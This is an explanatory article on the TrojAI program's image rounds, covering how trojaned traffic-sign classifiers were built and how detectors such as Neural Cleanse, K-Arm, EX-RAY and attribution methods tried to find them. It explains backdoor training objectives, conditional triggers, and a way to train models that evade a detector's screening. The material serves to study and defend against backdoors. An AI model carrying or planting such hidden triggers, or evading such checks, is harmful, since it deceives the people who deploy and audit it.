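# The TrojAI image-classification rounds: detecting trojans in synthetic traffic-sign classifiers, 2020–2021

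## What did the TrojAI image rounds ask a detector to do?

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a research program on hidden sabotage in neural networks, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. In the first four rounds, held in 2020 and 2021, research teams worked on thousands of image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The pictures showed invented traffic signs pasted onto photographs of roads. About half of the classifiers behaved normally. The others behaved normally unless a particular patch or color change appeared in the picture, which made them return a wrong label that their makers had chosen. The teams had to write software that could tell the two groups apart.

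The hidden behavior is called a trojan, or backdoor, and the change to the picture that activates it is called the trigger. The classic example is *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to recognize US stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to copies of some of the stop-sign training pictures and labeled those copies "speed limit". The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. The researchers then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labeled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

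Someone who checks this network in the usual way, by measuring its accuracy on new road pictures, will see 89.3% and suspect nothing, because none of the pictures has a yellow square in the right place to activate the trojan. Only someone who already knows the trigger can test the network on pictures that contain it. Researchers who make trojaned networks use this test to confirm that the trojan works. In *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) measure accuracy on clean pictures and, separately, how often pictures with the trigger produce the planned wrong label.

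Even with a clear definition, a trojan can be hard to recognize. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report, that a network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may hold a trojan or may just have learned badly. Adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters to fool an already trained network, add to the confusion because they work on clean networks as well as trojaned ones. If a patch on a stop sign changes the label, it could be a trigger that somebody trained in, or it could exploit a weakness that nobody planned. The test organizers tried to limit the problem by training networks that were both accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but false alarms remained a major issue throughout the program.

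### What the buyer has and lacks

TrojAI assumed a customer who has bought or downloaded a trained network and must decide whether to use it. The *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), a call for proposals which the U.S. Army Research Office issued with IARPA, gives this customer full access to the network's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and code. The customer can run the network on any picture and may also have some clean examples of the signs it should recognize. Round 1 provided 100 such images for each of five classes of sign. The customer does not have the training data, a record of the training, or any picture that carries the trigger.

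In its call, the Army Research Office treats guarding the training data, instead of detecting trojans later, as unrealistic. It reasons that data sets can reach a billion items and that many developers start from someone else's published network and retrain it slightly. Retraining may not remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned network for US signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new network was 74.9% accurate on clean pictures and 61.6% accurate when the old trigger was present. The accuracy of a network without a trojan, retrained the same way, fell only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

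The call also barred people from inspecting the hidden networks to make the decision, and detectors from pasting every possible trigger onto a picture to see whether the label changed. The organizers meant to make the range of triggers too large to try them all anyway. The call did allow searches that use the network's own behavior to narrow the possibilities.

IARPA presented the program to prospective bidders in February 2019 and issued the call for proposals in May. Work began in 2020 under a two-year plan that IARPA later extended. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, developed the reference data sets and operated the challenge (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, 2020). The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) worked with NIST on testing and wrote open-source software that produces trojaned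 data and networks in bulk (Karra and colleagues). Research teams under contract built the detectors, and outside teams could also enter the public leaderboard.

### One submission from start to finish

A team first downloaded the training set. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes the Round 1 set as 1,000 networks, each in its own folder with clean example images and a small file recording whether the network held a trojan. The team could inspect and run these networks, and train a detector on the differences between the trojaned and clean ones. The call set no hardware limit for this stage.

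Next the team packed its detector into a container, a single file that bundles a program with all the software it needs, and shared the file with NIST through Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files every few minutes and put them in a queue. It copied each container in turn into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with no network connection. According to NIST's *Submission*, the server then started the detector once for every hidden network and gave it the network file, a folder of clean images and some empty disk space. The detector had to write the probability that the network held a trojan, as a number between 0 and 1, to a results file. If the number was missing or unreadable, NIST entered 0.5.

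The planned running time in the call was 24 hours for the 100 hidden networks in the first stage, or about 15 minutes each. The detector had to judge each network without using anything it had found in the others. NIST also suppressed the container's printed output during the official run to keep teams from using it to extract details of the hidden networks.

The program wanted a tool that works without human help, so it ran the teams' software on hidden networks in a sealed setup. Sending the networks to the teams and asking for their answers would have been simpler, but it would have let people solve hard cases by hand. Research code tends to run with its author close by, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the sealed setup demanded sturdier software than the teams were used to writing.

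The hidden networks came in two sets, a test set that determined the leaderboard score and a holdout set. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, so a team could keep whatever changes raised its score and gradually overfit its detector to the test set without ever seeing it. The holdout set was meant to reveal this. When Round 1 ended, NIST ran every container that had met the pass mark on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) concludes that the teams had "collectively" not overfit the test set, since several of them met the mark again. That seems fair for the group, though two of the five containers listed had passed on the test set and missed the mark on the holdout set.

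### Cross-entropy and the pass mark

NIST scored the probabilities by cross-entropy. Let *y* be 1 if a network is trojaned and 0 if it is clean, and let *p* be the detector's probability that it is trojaned. The penalty for that network is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. One of the two terms is always zero, so the penalty is just minus the logarithm of whatever probability the detector gave to the truth. The score is the average penalty over all the hidden networks, and lower is better.

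| Probability given to the correct answer | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.707 | 0.347 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

A detector that has learned nothing and returns 0.5 for every network has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.693, while a perfect detector scores 0. The call set the goal of closing half that gap, so the Round 1 pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. A detector that gave the correct answer a probability of about 0.71 on every network would score almost exactly that.

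The loss from a mistake depends heavily on how confident the detector was. Suppose a detector judges 100 networks, gets 94 right with complete certainty, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 on the other six. Each error adds a loss of 6.91, so the average is 0.41 and the detector fails. If the same detector kept its probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, the loss on its correct answers would rise slightly, but the loss on each of the six errors would fall to 3.00. The average would then be 0.23 and the detector would pass comfortably, although it would be no better at finding trojans. A detector that only returns 0.89 or 0.11 can be wrong about 11 networks in 100 and still match the pass mark.

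Cross-entropy was a good choice of measure because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a detector gets its best expected score by reporting the probability that the evidence supports. But it also penalizes single errors heavily, which makes the score sensitive to mislabeled networks. In Round 1, a software bug left two of the 100 test networks labeled "poisoned" even though they contained no trojan. A detector that correctly gave both of them a trojan probability of 0.001 would have 0.14 added to its average cross-entropy because of those labels, about 40% of the total that the pass mark allows.

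### Ranking instead of probabilities

The leaderboard also showed ROC-AUC, which depends only on the order of the probabilities. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher probability than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The name is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, analysts move a cutoff from 0 to 1, treat every network above it as trojaned, and plot the share of trojaned networks caught against the share of clean networks wrongly flagged.

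ROC-AUC and cross-entropy can disagree widely. A detector that returns 0.2 for every trojaned network and 0.1 for every clean one ranks them perfectly, so its ROC-AUC is 1. But on an evenly split test set its cross-entropy is 0.86, worse than the 0.693 it would get by returning 0.5 every time. Milder disagreements also occurred in practice. One container in the Round 1 holdout run had an ROC-AUC of 0.895, which means it scored the trojaned network higher in about nine out of ten pairs of one trojaned and one clean network, but it missed the pass mark with a cross-entropy of 0.399.

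Reese and colleagues saw the same pattern across the early detectors. The detectors were often right with a cutoff at 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. A stated probability of 90% did not mean a detector was right nine times in ten. Teams spent a good deal of time on calibration and soon learned to clip extreme answers, as in the example of the six errors. This improved scores without improving detection, and the program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure, after the image rounds had ended. NIST's *Results*, a leaderboard guide that lists rounds up to the ninth, still selects each team's best submission by lowest cross-entropy.

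ROC-AUC also has a weakness, because a detector can earn a perfect ROC-AUC without providing a usable threshold for rejecting a network. The buyer in TrojAI's scenario needs that threshold, since they have only one network to judge and no others to rank it against. If a detector gave every trojaned network a score of 0.2 and every clean one 0.1, its ranking would be perfect, but a buyer who rejected only networks scoring above 0.5 would accept every trojaned one.

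## How were the trojaned traffic-sign models built, and what changed in each round?

NIST built 5,759 models for the four rounds and trained each one on its own set of synthetic traffic-sign images. Because NIST made the images and their labels, it knew which models held a trojan, what the trigger looked like and how often the trigger appeared in training. It published this information only for the models in the training sets.

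### One training picture

Each image began as a drawing of an invented sign, usually a colored shape with a symbol in the middle. NIST had 600 possible signs, and each Round 1 model was trained to distinguish five of them. The software from Karra and colleagues handles the sign, the trigger and the road photograph separately, and can rotate, resize, blur or recolor each one before merging it with another. NIST tilted the sign to simulate a camera angle and placed it somewhere on a photograph of an urban or rural road. It varied the weather and added image noise. It also mirrored images, rotated them by up to 30 degrees, zoomed and shifted them by up to 10%, and cropped them from 256 × 256 pixels to 224 × 224.

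This much variety forces a model to learn the sign itself rather than one fixed arrangement of pixels, and it also makes the trojan more robust. A trigger that failed whenever the light or camera angle changed would be of little use to an attacker. Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) assume in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions* that any trigger worth worrying about survives small changes.

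To make a model misread sign 2 as sign 3, for example, NIST would paste a red triangle onto the sign in some pictures of sign 2 and change their training labels to 3. The software's records also give every picture a true label, which stays 2 for the altered pictures, but the model learns only from the training label. Ordinary pictures of sign 2 have 2 for both labels.

Sikka and colleagues write the usual training objective for a trojaned model as the sum of two penalties:

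Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*), *c*) + Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*)

The first sum runs over clean pictures *x* with true class *c*. The second runs over pictures *x*′ that contain the trigger, with *t* as the target class. The penalty ℓ is large when the model's output *f* gives the label, *c* or *t*, a low probability. Training reduces both sums together, so the model learns to classify clean signs correctly and to output *t* when the trigger is present.

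These two sums leave the model an easy way out. It can treat the red triangle as one more feature of sign 3 and answer "3" wherever a triangle appears. That gives a universal trigger, which is fine if NIST wants one, but it spoils a trigger meant only for sign 2. NIST therefore put the triangle on signs from non-source classes too and kept their correct labels, which in effect adds a third sum:

Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*″), *c*)

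Here *x*″ is a picture of a non-source sign with the trigger. The model must now classify sign 2 with a triangle as 3, but sign 5 with the same triangle as 5, so its output must depend on both the sign and the triangle. As a result, someone who pastes the right trigger onto the wrong sign will see nothing unusual.

NIST trained the models from scratch, each from a different random starting point, so two models with the same task could have very different weights. According to Reese and colleagues, this made trojans harder to detect by weight analysis, which judges a model from its parameters alone, than in later rounds, when the organizers inserted trojans into pretrained networks and the weights barely changed. Training one image classifier took 5 to 10 hours on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. NIST trained more models than it used, with 867 left over from Round 3 and 1,835 from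 Round 4. Some of these had missed the accuracy standard, and others were extras.

The model counts in this table come from Reese and colleagues.

| Round | Training / test / holdout models | Classes and architectures | Triggers in trojaned models | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 5 classes, 3 architectures | One universal polygon | Ordinary |
| 2 | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 5 to 25 classes, 22 architectures | One polygon or Instagram filter, working on 1, 2 or all classes | Ordinary |
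| 3 | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | As in Round 2 | As in Round 2 | Adversarial |
| 4 | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 16 architectures | One or two polygons or filters, some conditional on class, position or color | Adversarial |

### Round 1: polygons on five signs

Each trojaned model in Round 1 had a single trigger, a polygon of one random color with 3 to 12 sides, that worked on signs of every class. NIST varied three factors that might make a trojan harder to detect. The architecture was ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121, which are standard designs for image classifiers. The trigger size was about 6% or about 20% of the sign's area, give or take four percentage points. The trigger fraction, which NIST defined as the share of the pictures in the target class that carry the trigger, was about 10% or about 50%, give or take five percentage points.

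NIST plotted detection scores against three factors, including trigger size and frequency, and the points scattered about evenly. It concluded that none of the three predicted how difficult a trojan was to detect. Because NIST judged this by looking at the plots, the result rules out a strong effect but not a modest one. The result may also reflect how easy the round was. Even the weakest triggers covered about 2% of the sign and appeared in about 5% of the target-class pictures, and a universal trigger in a five-class model leaves only five possible target classes to check.

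The bug that mislabeled two of the test models also affected the training set. In a notice to the teams, NIST reported two mislabeled training models, but its documentation for the round lists four, plus the two in the test set. The four probably include the two test models, listed a second time under older numbers, because one of them is number 1088 and a set of 1,000 models numbered from zero should end at 999. The bug did not affect the holdout set.

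### Round 2: filters and chosen source classes

Round 2 changed nearly every part of the setup. According to NIST's documentation for the round, *image-classification-aug2020*, each model now had between 5 and 25 classes and one of 22 architectures, ranging from SqueezeNet, which has very few parameters, to a 152-layer ResNet. The backgrounds came from KITTI and Cityscapes, two collections of street photographs for self-driving car research, and from a set of Swedish road pictures. Teams received 10 or 20 clean example pictures per class.

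Half of the trojaned models still had polygon triggers. The other half had Instagram-filter triggers, which recolor the whole picture as a photo app does, for example with a sepia tone. NIST used five filters: Gotham, Nashville, Kelvin, Lomo and Toaster. Many detectors search for a compact patch that changes the label, but a filter has no such patch. Filters also change the pixel values by a large amount, although a person would still recognize the sign.

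In Round 2, NIST also varied the number of source classes, so that a trigger worked on one class, two, or all of them. Class-specific triggers were therefore already present in that round, although the program's later descriptions group them with the conditional triggers of Round 4. Sikka and colleagues describe a trojan by a set of source classes *S* and a target class *t* outside *S*. The model returns *t* for a triggered picture whenever the clean picture belongs to a class in *S*. In a 25-class model, a detector has to consider at most 25 targets if *S* contains every other class, but 25 × 24 = 600 pairs of source and target if *S* contains just one unknown class.

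The triggers also varied more. The trigger fraction ranged from 1% to 50%. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) measured the polygons in the 276 training models that had them and found sizes from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Those areas equal squares about 9 and 57 pixels wide, in a picture 224 pixels wide.

### False alarms in clean models

The wide range of trigger sizes could lead detectors to flag clean models as trojaned. Liu and colleagues describe a clean Round 2 model, number 123, with two classes of sign that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol in the center. Two detectors that search for triggers by optimization both flagged the model as trojaned. One had constructed a patch that made the model classify the first sign as the second, and the patch resembled the second sign's symbol.

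The detector was right that the patch changed the label, but nobody had trained that behavior into the model. It came from the similarity between the two signs, and any accurate model for those signs would probably share it. Liu and colleagues call such a patch a natural trigger and report that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in Round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to tell from real ones. Patch size did not reliably separate the two. When their search allowed patches of up to 3,200 pixels, enough to cover the largest real triggers, it raised false alarms on more than 400 of the 552 clean models. A smaller limit reduced false alarms but could miss trojans with large triggers.

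Adversarial examples create a similar problem, especially universal ones, in which a single change fools a model on many different pictures. Ordinary mistakes can also mislead a detector. If a model already confuses two signs, almost any small patch may make it misread one as the other. NIST required accuracy above 99% partly for this reason, but a high average can hide poor accuracy on one class. With 25 equally common classes, an overall error rate of 1% could come from a single class that the model misreads a quarter of the time.

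Round 2 ended early. On October 29, 2020, Kulp-McDowall (2020) told the teams in *Round 3 is Now Live!* that the program was moving straight to the next round because of the progress so far and "concerns over false positives in the Round 2 data". The organizers ran the detectors that teams were still sharing with them on the Round 3 test set. That set had twice as many models, but the time limit for a submission rose only from 24 to 36 hours, so the average time allowed per model fell from 10 minutes to 7.5.

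### Round 3: adversarial training

Round 3 followed the Round 2 design for signs, triggers and architectures, but NIST trained the models partly on adversarial examples, hoping to remove some of the accidental weaknesses that detectors had mistaken for trojans. During training, it repeatedly used two methods to look for small changes to a picture that would make the current model fail, then trained the model to give the intended label anyway.

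Projected gradient descent, or PGD, works in several steps. The gradient of the penalty ℓ shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would push the model further toward an error. PGD moves each pixel a little in the harmful direction, computes the gradient again for the altered picture, and repeats:

*x* ← clip(*x* + α · sign(∇ℓ))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" keeps each pixel within a fixed distance ε of its original value. According to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, the documentation for the round, the number of steps was 2, 4, 8 or 16, and α was 2ε divided by that number. With ε = 8/255 and eight steps, each step shifts a pixel by 2 levels on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, and the total change can't exceed 8 levels. The steps add up to twice the limit, so a pixel that has moved straight to the limit can still return to its original value if the gradient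 changes direction.

PGD takes a lot of computation because every step needs another gradient. The second method, "Fast is Better than Free", is named after a 2020 paper by Wong, Rice and Kolter, who showed that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point inside the permitted range. NIST set the step length to 1.2ε, again with clipping.

For both methods, NIST set ε at 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255 and attacked either 10% or 30% of the batches, the small groups of pictures a model trains on at once. That makes 24 combinations for PGD and 6 for the faster method. NIST varied these settings to see whether the kind of adversarial training affected how easy a trojan was to detect.

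Adversarial training seems to have partly reduced false alarms. Liu and colleagues found a lower rate in Round 3 than in Round 2, although there were still many when they allowed large triggers. In Round 2, their basic detector searched for polygons of up to 900 pixels and flagged 218 of the 552 clean models. In Round 3, they raised the limit to 1,600 pixels and it flagged 208 of 504, which is about the same share despite a much more permissive search.

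The problem persisted for two reasons. First, even at the highest setting, adversarial training made only faint changes across the picture, altering each pixel by about 6% of its range. A polygon trigger is an opaque patch that can replace the pixels beneath it with any color, so a model may learn to resist the faint changes and still be fooled by the patch. Second, no training method could make two blue octagons look less alike.

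### Round 4: conditional triggers

In Round 4 NIST kept adversarial training and made the triggers more selective. A trojaned model could have one trigger or two, and a trigger could depend on conditions. Reese and colleagues describe three kinds:

- **Class:** the trigger works only on signs of its source class, as some triggers already did in Round 2.
- **Position:** the trigger works only in a certain place, such as the lower left of the sign. The same polygon in the upper right has no effect.
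- **Color:** the trigger works only in a certain color. A red polygon might change the label while a blue one of the same shape does nothing.

A model learns a condition from counterexamples, just as it learns to ignore the triangle on sign 5. NIST often included pictures with incorrect or nonfunctioning triggers under their correct labels. If the polygon must be red, the model also trains on correctly labeled pictures with polygons in other colors, and so learns that a polygon alone should not change the label.

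The simplest mapping is one-to-one, in which one trigger turns one source class into one target class. A model could have two of these. For example, one trigger might turn class 2 into class 3 while another turns class 5 into class 1. In a one-to-two mapping, both triggers act on the same source class but lead to different targets, so that a red polygon turns class 2 into class 3 and a blue polygon turns it into class 4. This works only if the model can tell the triggers apart. A second trigger gives an attacker more options, but it doesn't necessarily make the trojan harder to detect, since finding either trigger is enough to show that the model is trojaned.

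Other, less obvious changes also made the round harder. Liu and colleagues report that NIST cut the number of clean example images from between 10 and 20 to between 2 and 5. A detector that searches for triggers tests each candidate on these images, and a meaningless patch is much more likely to make a model misclassify three images than twenty. When searching for polygons with a limit of 1,200 pixels, the researchers' basic detector flagged 355 of the 504 clean training models, or 70%. Liu and colleagues also count 361 trojaned training models with filter triggers and 143 with polygon triggers, whereas the two earlier rounds had split them evenly. The number of architectures fell from 22 in Round 3 to 16, according to *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a paper on removing trojans from trained models.

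The catalog record, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2020), lists 1,008 models in the training set, half of them trojaned, while Reese and colleagues give 1,007.

By this stage NIST was recording 60 properties of every model, including 11 for each of the two possible triggers. Reese and colleagues estimate that the properties they selected and could control allowed about 900 million different models. They had around 300 to analyze, roughly one in every three million, so even a large test set could include only a tiny fraction of the possible models.

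## How did the leading detectors look for trojans?

Many of the detectors tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Others measured how the model's neurons responded to clean pictures, or examined its weights without any pictures. IceTorch, the team that led Round 1, appears not to have published a description of its method.

### Trigger inversion

If a model has a trojan with target class *t*, a detector can look for it without knowing the trigger. It pastes a patch onto clean pictures, measures how close the model comes to classifying them as *t*, and adjusts the patch until the model does so. This method is called trigger inversion, and the standard version comes from Neural Cleanse, a detector that Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019.

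The patch consists of a mask *M* and a pattern *P*. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and the pattern supplies the new colors. A clean picture *x* with the patch becomes

*x*′ = (1 − *M*) · *x* + *M* · *P*

The search looks for the *M* and *P* that minimize, over a set of clean pictures,

ℓ(*f*(*x*′), *t*) + α‖*M*‖₁

The first term is small when the model gives *t* a high probability. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it grows with the size of the patch. α sets the weight of the second term. As in PGD, the gradient shows how to change each pixel, but here a single patch has to work on all the pictures.

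A large enough patch works on any model, so finding one that works is little evidence of a trojan. As Liu and colleagues point out, covering 80% of a picture with a sample of class *t* will very likely make the model answer *t*. Neural Cleanse therefore runs the search for every class and compares the sizes of the patches, reporting a trojan if one is exceptionally small compared with the others.

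The search needs the model's weights, to compute gradients, and a few clean pictures of each class, but no labeled trojaned models to learn from. It suits polygon triggers, which are patches of fixed color, but not Instagram filters, which change every pixel by an amount that depends on its original color. A mask covering the whole picture would incur the maximum size penalty, and the fixed pattern would hide the sign instead of tinting it.

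### K-Arm optimization

Neural Cleanse needs one search per class to find a universal trigger, but one per source-target pair to find a class-specific trigger, or 600 searches for a model with 25 classes. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class model from Round 2 in 15 hours, while the test server allowed an average of 10 minutes.

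A detector that saves time by running each search for 10 steps and continuing only with the smallest patches can discard the true target class, because the search for that class may progress slowly at first. This happened in one 14-class model, where the true target's patch was still larger than most of the others after 10 steps.

The researchers, from Purdue and Rutgers, instead treated the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces many slot machines with unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. In K-Arm, each arm is a possible target class or source-target pair, and each pull is a short round of optimization that tries to shrink that arm's patch. A patch counts only if it makes the model classify more than 99% of the clean pictures as the target class.

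Every arm gets two rounds to begin with. After that, K-Arm picks a random arm 30% of the time, which gives slow starters another chance. Otherwise it picks the arm with the highest score:

score = (first patch size − current patch size) / time spent + 100,000 / current patch size

(The published formula reverses the first subtraction, but the text makes clear that shrinking should raise the score.) The second term is 10 for a patch of size 10,000 and 333 for one of size 300, so the score favors fast-shrinking patches at first and small ones later. At the end, K-Arm reports a trojan if the size of the smallest patch, ‖*M*‖₁, is below 300. Polygons in Round 2 covered up to 3,200 pixels, so this rule relies on finding a smaller patch that activates the same trojan.

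Running two rounds for each of 625 arms still takes a lot of computation, so K-Arm screens the source-target pairs first. The poisoned training pictures still look mostly like the source class, so the model tends to give the target class a raised score even on clean source pictures. K-Arm keeps a source-target pair only if the target ranks in the top quarter of classes on at least 90% of the clean source pictures.

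K-Arm's last addition helps distinguish trojans from signs that look alike. If two signs are similar, a small patch can turn either one into the other. With a trojan, a small patch turns the source into the target, but the reverse usually takes a much larger one. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions and divides one score by the other.

Shen and colleagues tested each addition on the clean training models and those with polygon triggers. These are the Round 2 results:

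| Method | Accuracy | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-step shortcut | 51% | 3,708 |
| K-Arm alone | 76% | 1,957 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 75% | 141 |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and two-way search | 89% | 341 |

Two-thirds of these models were clean, so a detector that labeled every model clean would have scored 67%. Compared with that baseline, K-Arm alone was only modestly useful. It became practical with pre-screening and accurate with the two-way search.

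In samples of 100 trojaned models from each round, the true target had the smallest patch in only 60% to 70% of models after the first two pulls. More searching raised the share to about 90% but did not expose the remaining trojans. An attacker can also train a model to evade the pre-screening. The researchers tested this on ten small photo classifiers by adding a training penalty that kept the target's score low on clean pictures. A moderate penalty reduced detection from 100% to 70%, but it also reduced the models' ordinary accuracy from 80% to 71%, which a buyer might notice.

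### Inverting filters

K-Arm's published method does not cover filter triggers. For those, the Purdue-Rutgers team used a search from its earlier detector, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS). This search looks for a kernel instead of a patch. A kernel is a set of weights used to recalculate every part of the picture by the same rule, so it can imitate a color filter even when the team doesn't know which filters the attacker used.

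Limiting the patch size doesn't help when a trigger changes every pixel. Liu and colleagues instead required the altered picture to stay similar to the original, as measured by a standard score that equals 1 for identical pictures. A person would find two pictures quite different if they scored below about 0.7.

Lowering the minimum similarity catches more trojans but raises more false alarms, the same tradeoff as with patch size. In Round 2, with a minimum of 0.9, the full detector caught 145 of the 276 filter trojans and raised 4 false alarms on the 552 clean models. With a minimum of 0.7, it caught 204 and raised 32 false alarms.

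### Symmetric feature differencing

Liu and colleagues also developed EX-RAY, a more thorough way to reject patches that exploit the similarity between signs. It takes a trigger that another detector has found and checks whether the trigger works by imitating the ordinary differences between the source and target classes.

It does this with the model's feature maps, the grids of numbers inside an image classifier that record where learned features appear. EX-RAY takes clean pictures of both classes and looks for the smallest set of maps that it can swap between them to make the labels swap too. Call this set *M*₁. It then repeats the search with clean source pictures and the same pictures carrying the suspected trigger, which gives a second set, *M*₂. The suspected trigger counts as natural if

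Σ min(*M*₁, *M*₂) > 0.8 · min(Σ *M*₁, Σ *M*₂)

or, in words, if the overlap exceeds 80% of the smaller set. EX-RAY also checks whether each set can do the other's job, since the search is partly random and may find different maps that have the same effect.

For the two blue octagonal signs in clean model 123, the sets shared many maps because the patch imitated the symbol that distinguishes the signs. In trojaned model 7, where the trigger was a purple polygon, the sets shared few maps.

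The swap has to work in both directions because a patch can change the label by hiding source-class features as well as by adding target-class features. In a test on Round 2 polygons, a version that only copied target features into source pictures caught 157 trojans, while the two-way version caught 198. Each had 19 false alarms.

Before this check, ABS had caught 254 of the 276 polygon trojans but raised 218 false alarms. EX-RAY removed more than nine-tenths of the false alarms but also rejected 56 real trojans. It added an average of 95 seconds per model to ABS's 337.

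EX-RAY missed one trojaned model in which the source and target signs differed mainly in whether the border was red or white. The trigger was a red polygon, so EX-RAY classified it as a natural difference between the signs. It also wrongly flagged a clean model with two nearly identical signs, because an arbitrary smudge was enough to change the label and resembled neither sign's features.

### SRI's attribution method

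The research institute SRI International took a different approach that does not require guessing what a trigger looks like. Sikka and colleagues argue that a trigger that still works when the light and angle change must depend on a small group of neurons, which they call ghost neurons. These neurons also respond to ordinary features of the target class, so their effects should be detectable in the model's response to clean pictures.

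The detector built by Sikka and colleagues uses attribution, a family of methods that estimate how much each neuron contributes to an output. Researchers normally use attribution to explain the label a model chose, but Sikka and colleagues applied it to the labels the model did not choose. For each possible target class, they ranked the neurons in the layer before the output by their contribution to that class, averaged over clean pictures. They then artificially switched on the neurons, starting from the top of the ranking, and measured how the model's accuracy changed. Accuracy should collapse after only a few neurons in a trojaned model and decline more gradually in a clean one.

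This gives one accuracy curve per class. A second neural network takes the curves as input and returns the probability that the model has a trojan. It takes the largest value of each feature across the classes, so it can handle any number of classes in any order. The detector needs the model's weights and some clean pictures, and training the second network requires a large collection of models labeled as clean or trojaned.

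Although the method assumes no particular trigger, it worked much better on some than on others. Sikka and colleagues report these ROC-AUC values for subsets of Round 2:

| Property of the trojan | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon trigger | 0.83 |
| Filter trigger | 0.65 |
| One source class | 0.55 |
| Two source classes | 0.63 |
| All classes are sources | 0.95 |
| At least 29% of the data poisoned | 0.78 |
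| Less than 29% poisoned | 0.62 |

The detector was barely better than guessing when the trojan had a single source class. Sikka and colleagues suggest that a trojan becomes easier to detect from clean pictures as the attacker poisons more classes. A method that relies on clean pictures is therefore weakest on class-specific triggers, which also made trigger inversion take so much computation.

### The topological prior

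Researchers at Stony Brook University and SRI later returned to trigger inversion, but used the results as input for a trained classifier. The search in *Trigger Hunting with a Topological Prior for Trojan Detection* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) only lowers the probability of the correct label. The picture may end up in any other class, so the search does not have to go through the long list of target classes.

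The search may find a patch that moves the picture into the wrong class, usually the closest one. The detector therefore runs the search three times per picture and rewards each new patch for differing from the earlier ones, which raises the chance that one of them leads to the real target class.

A second addition keeps the patch in one piece. Imagine the mask as a landscape whose height at each pixel is the mask's value. As the water level falls, peaks emerge as separate islands and later join up. Each island has a "birth" height, where its peak emerges, and a "death" height, where it merges with a higher island. The topological penalty is

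Σ (birth − death)²

over every island except the most prominent. Minimizing it flattens stray specks or joins them to the main patch, while leaving the patch free to take any shape.

The classifier then receives measurements of the patches, such as their size, their spread, the number of separate pieces and how well they change the label. On Round 4 models, the full method had an ROC-AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.89 without the topological penalty and 0.85 with just one patch per picture. The 0.03 drop from removing the penalty is smaller than the variation between test splits, which was about 0.06 for the full method. The penalty also cut the number of steps needed to find a usable patch from about 50 to 30.

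The number of labeled training models mattered more than either addition. The ROC-AUC was 0.77 with 25 models and 0.92 with 800. Most trojaned models in the Round 4 training set had filter triggers, which no compact patch can reproduce, so for those models the classifier was probably responding to some other difference in the patches rather than to a recovered trigger.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Topological Detection of Trojaned Neural Networks*, applied related mathematics to the model instead of the patch. They looked for loops in the connections between neurons and interpreted the loops as shortcuts that the trojan creates.

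### Adversarial perturbations

If a trojan is a shortcut to the target class, an ordinary adversarial attack may find it. *Cassandra* (Zhang, Mian and colleagues, 2020) computes universal adversarial perturbations from batches of as few as five clean samples and uses them as evidence of a trojan. *TOP* (Huster and Ekwedike, 2021) measures how well a perturbation made for one image works on others, because such perturbations transfer more readily in trojaned models. It does not need an exact copy of the trigger, although a better reconstruction usually separates trojaned and clean models more clearly.

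Both approaches depend on the attack finding the trojan before some other weakness. When Sikka and colleagues tested *Cassandra*, its ROC-AUC was 0.88 in Round 1 but 0.59 in Round 2, where the triggers included filters as well as polygons and the models had many more architectures. It rose to 0.71 in Round 3. Sikka and colleagues think adversarial training probably helped by making the attack more likely to find the trojan. Liu and colleagues add that similar signs make clean models just as sensitive to perturbations as trojaned ones, while a trojaned model with a large trigger may hardly react to small perturbations.

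### Black-box search

All of these methods need access to the model's internals, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, used only its outputs. They first took known polygon triggers and varied one property at a time. Replacing the polygon with a square still activated the trojan 80% to 100% of the time, and position made little difference within certain areas. Size and color mattered much more, with activation rates ranging from 0% to 100%.

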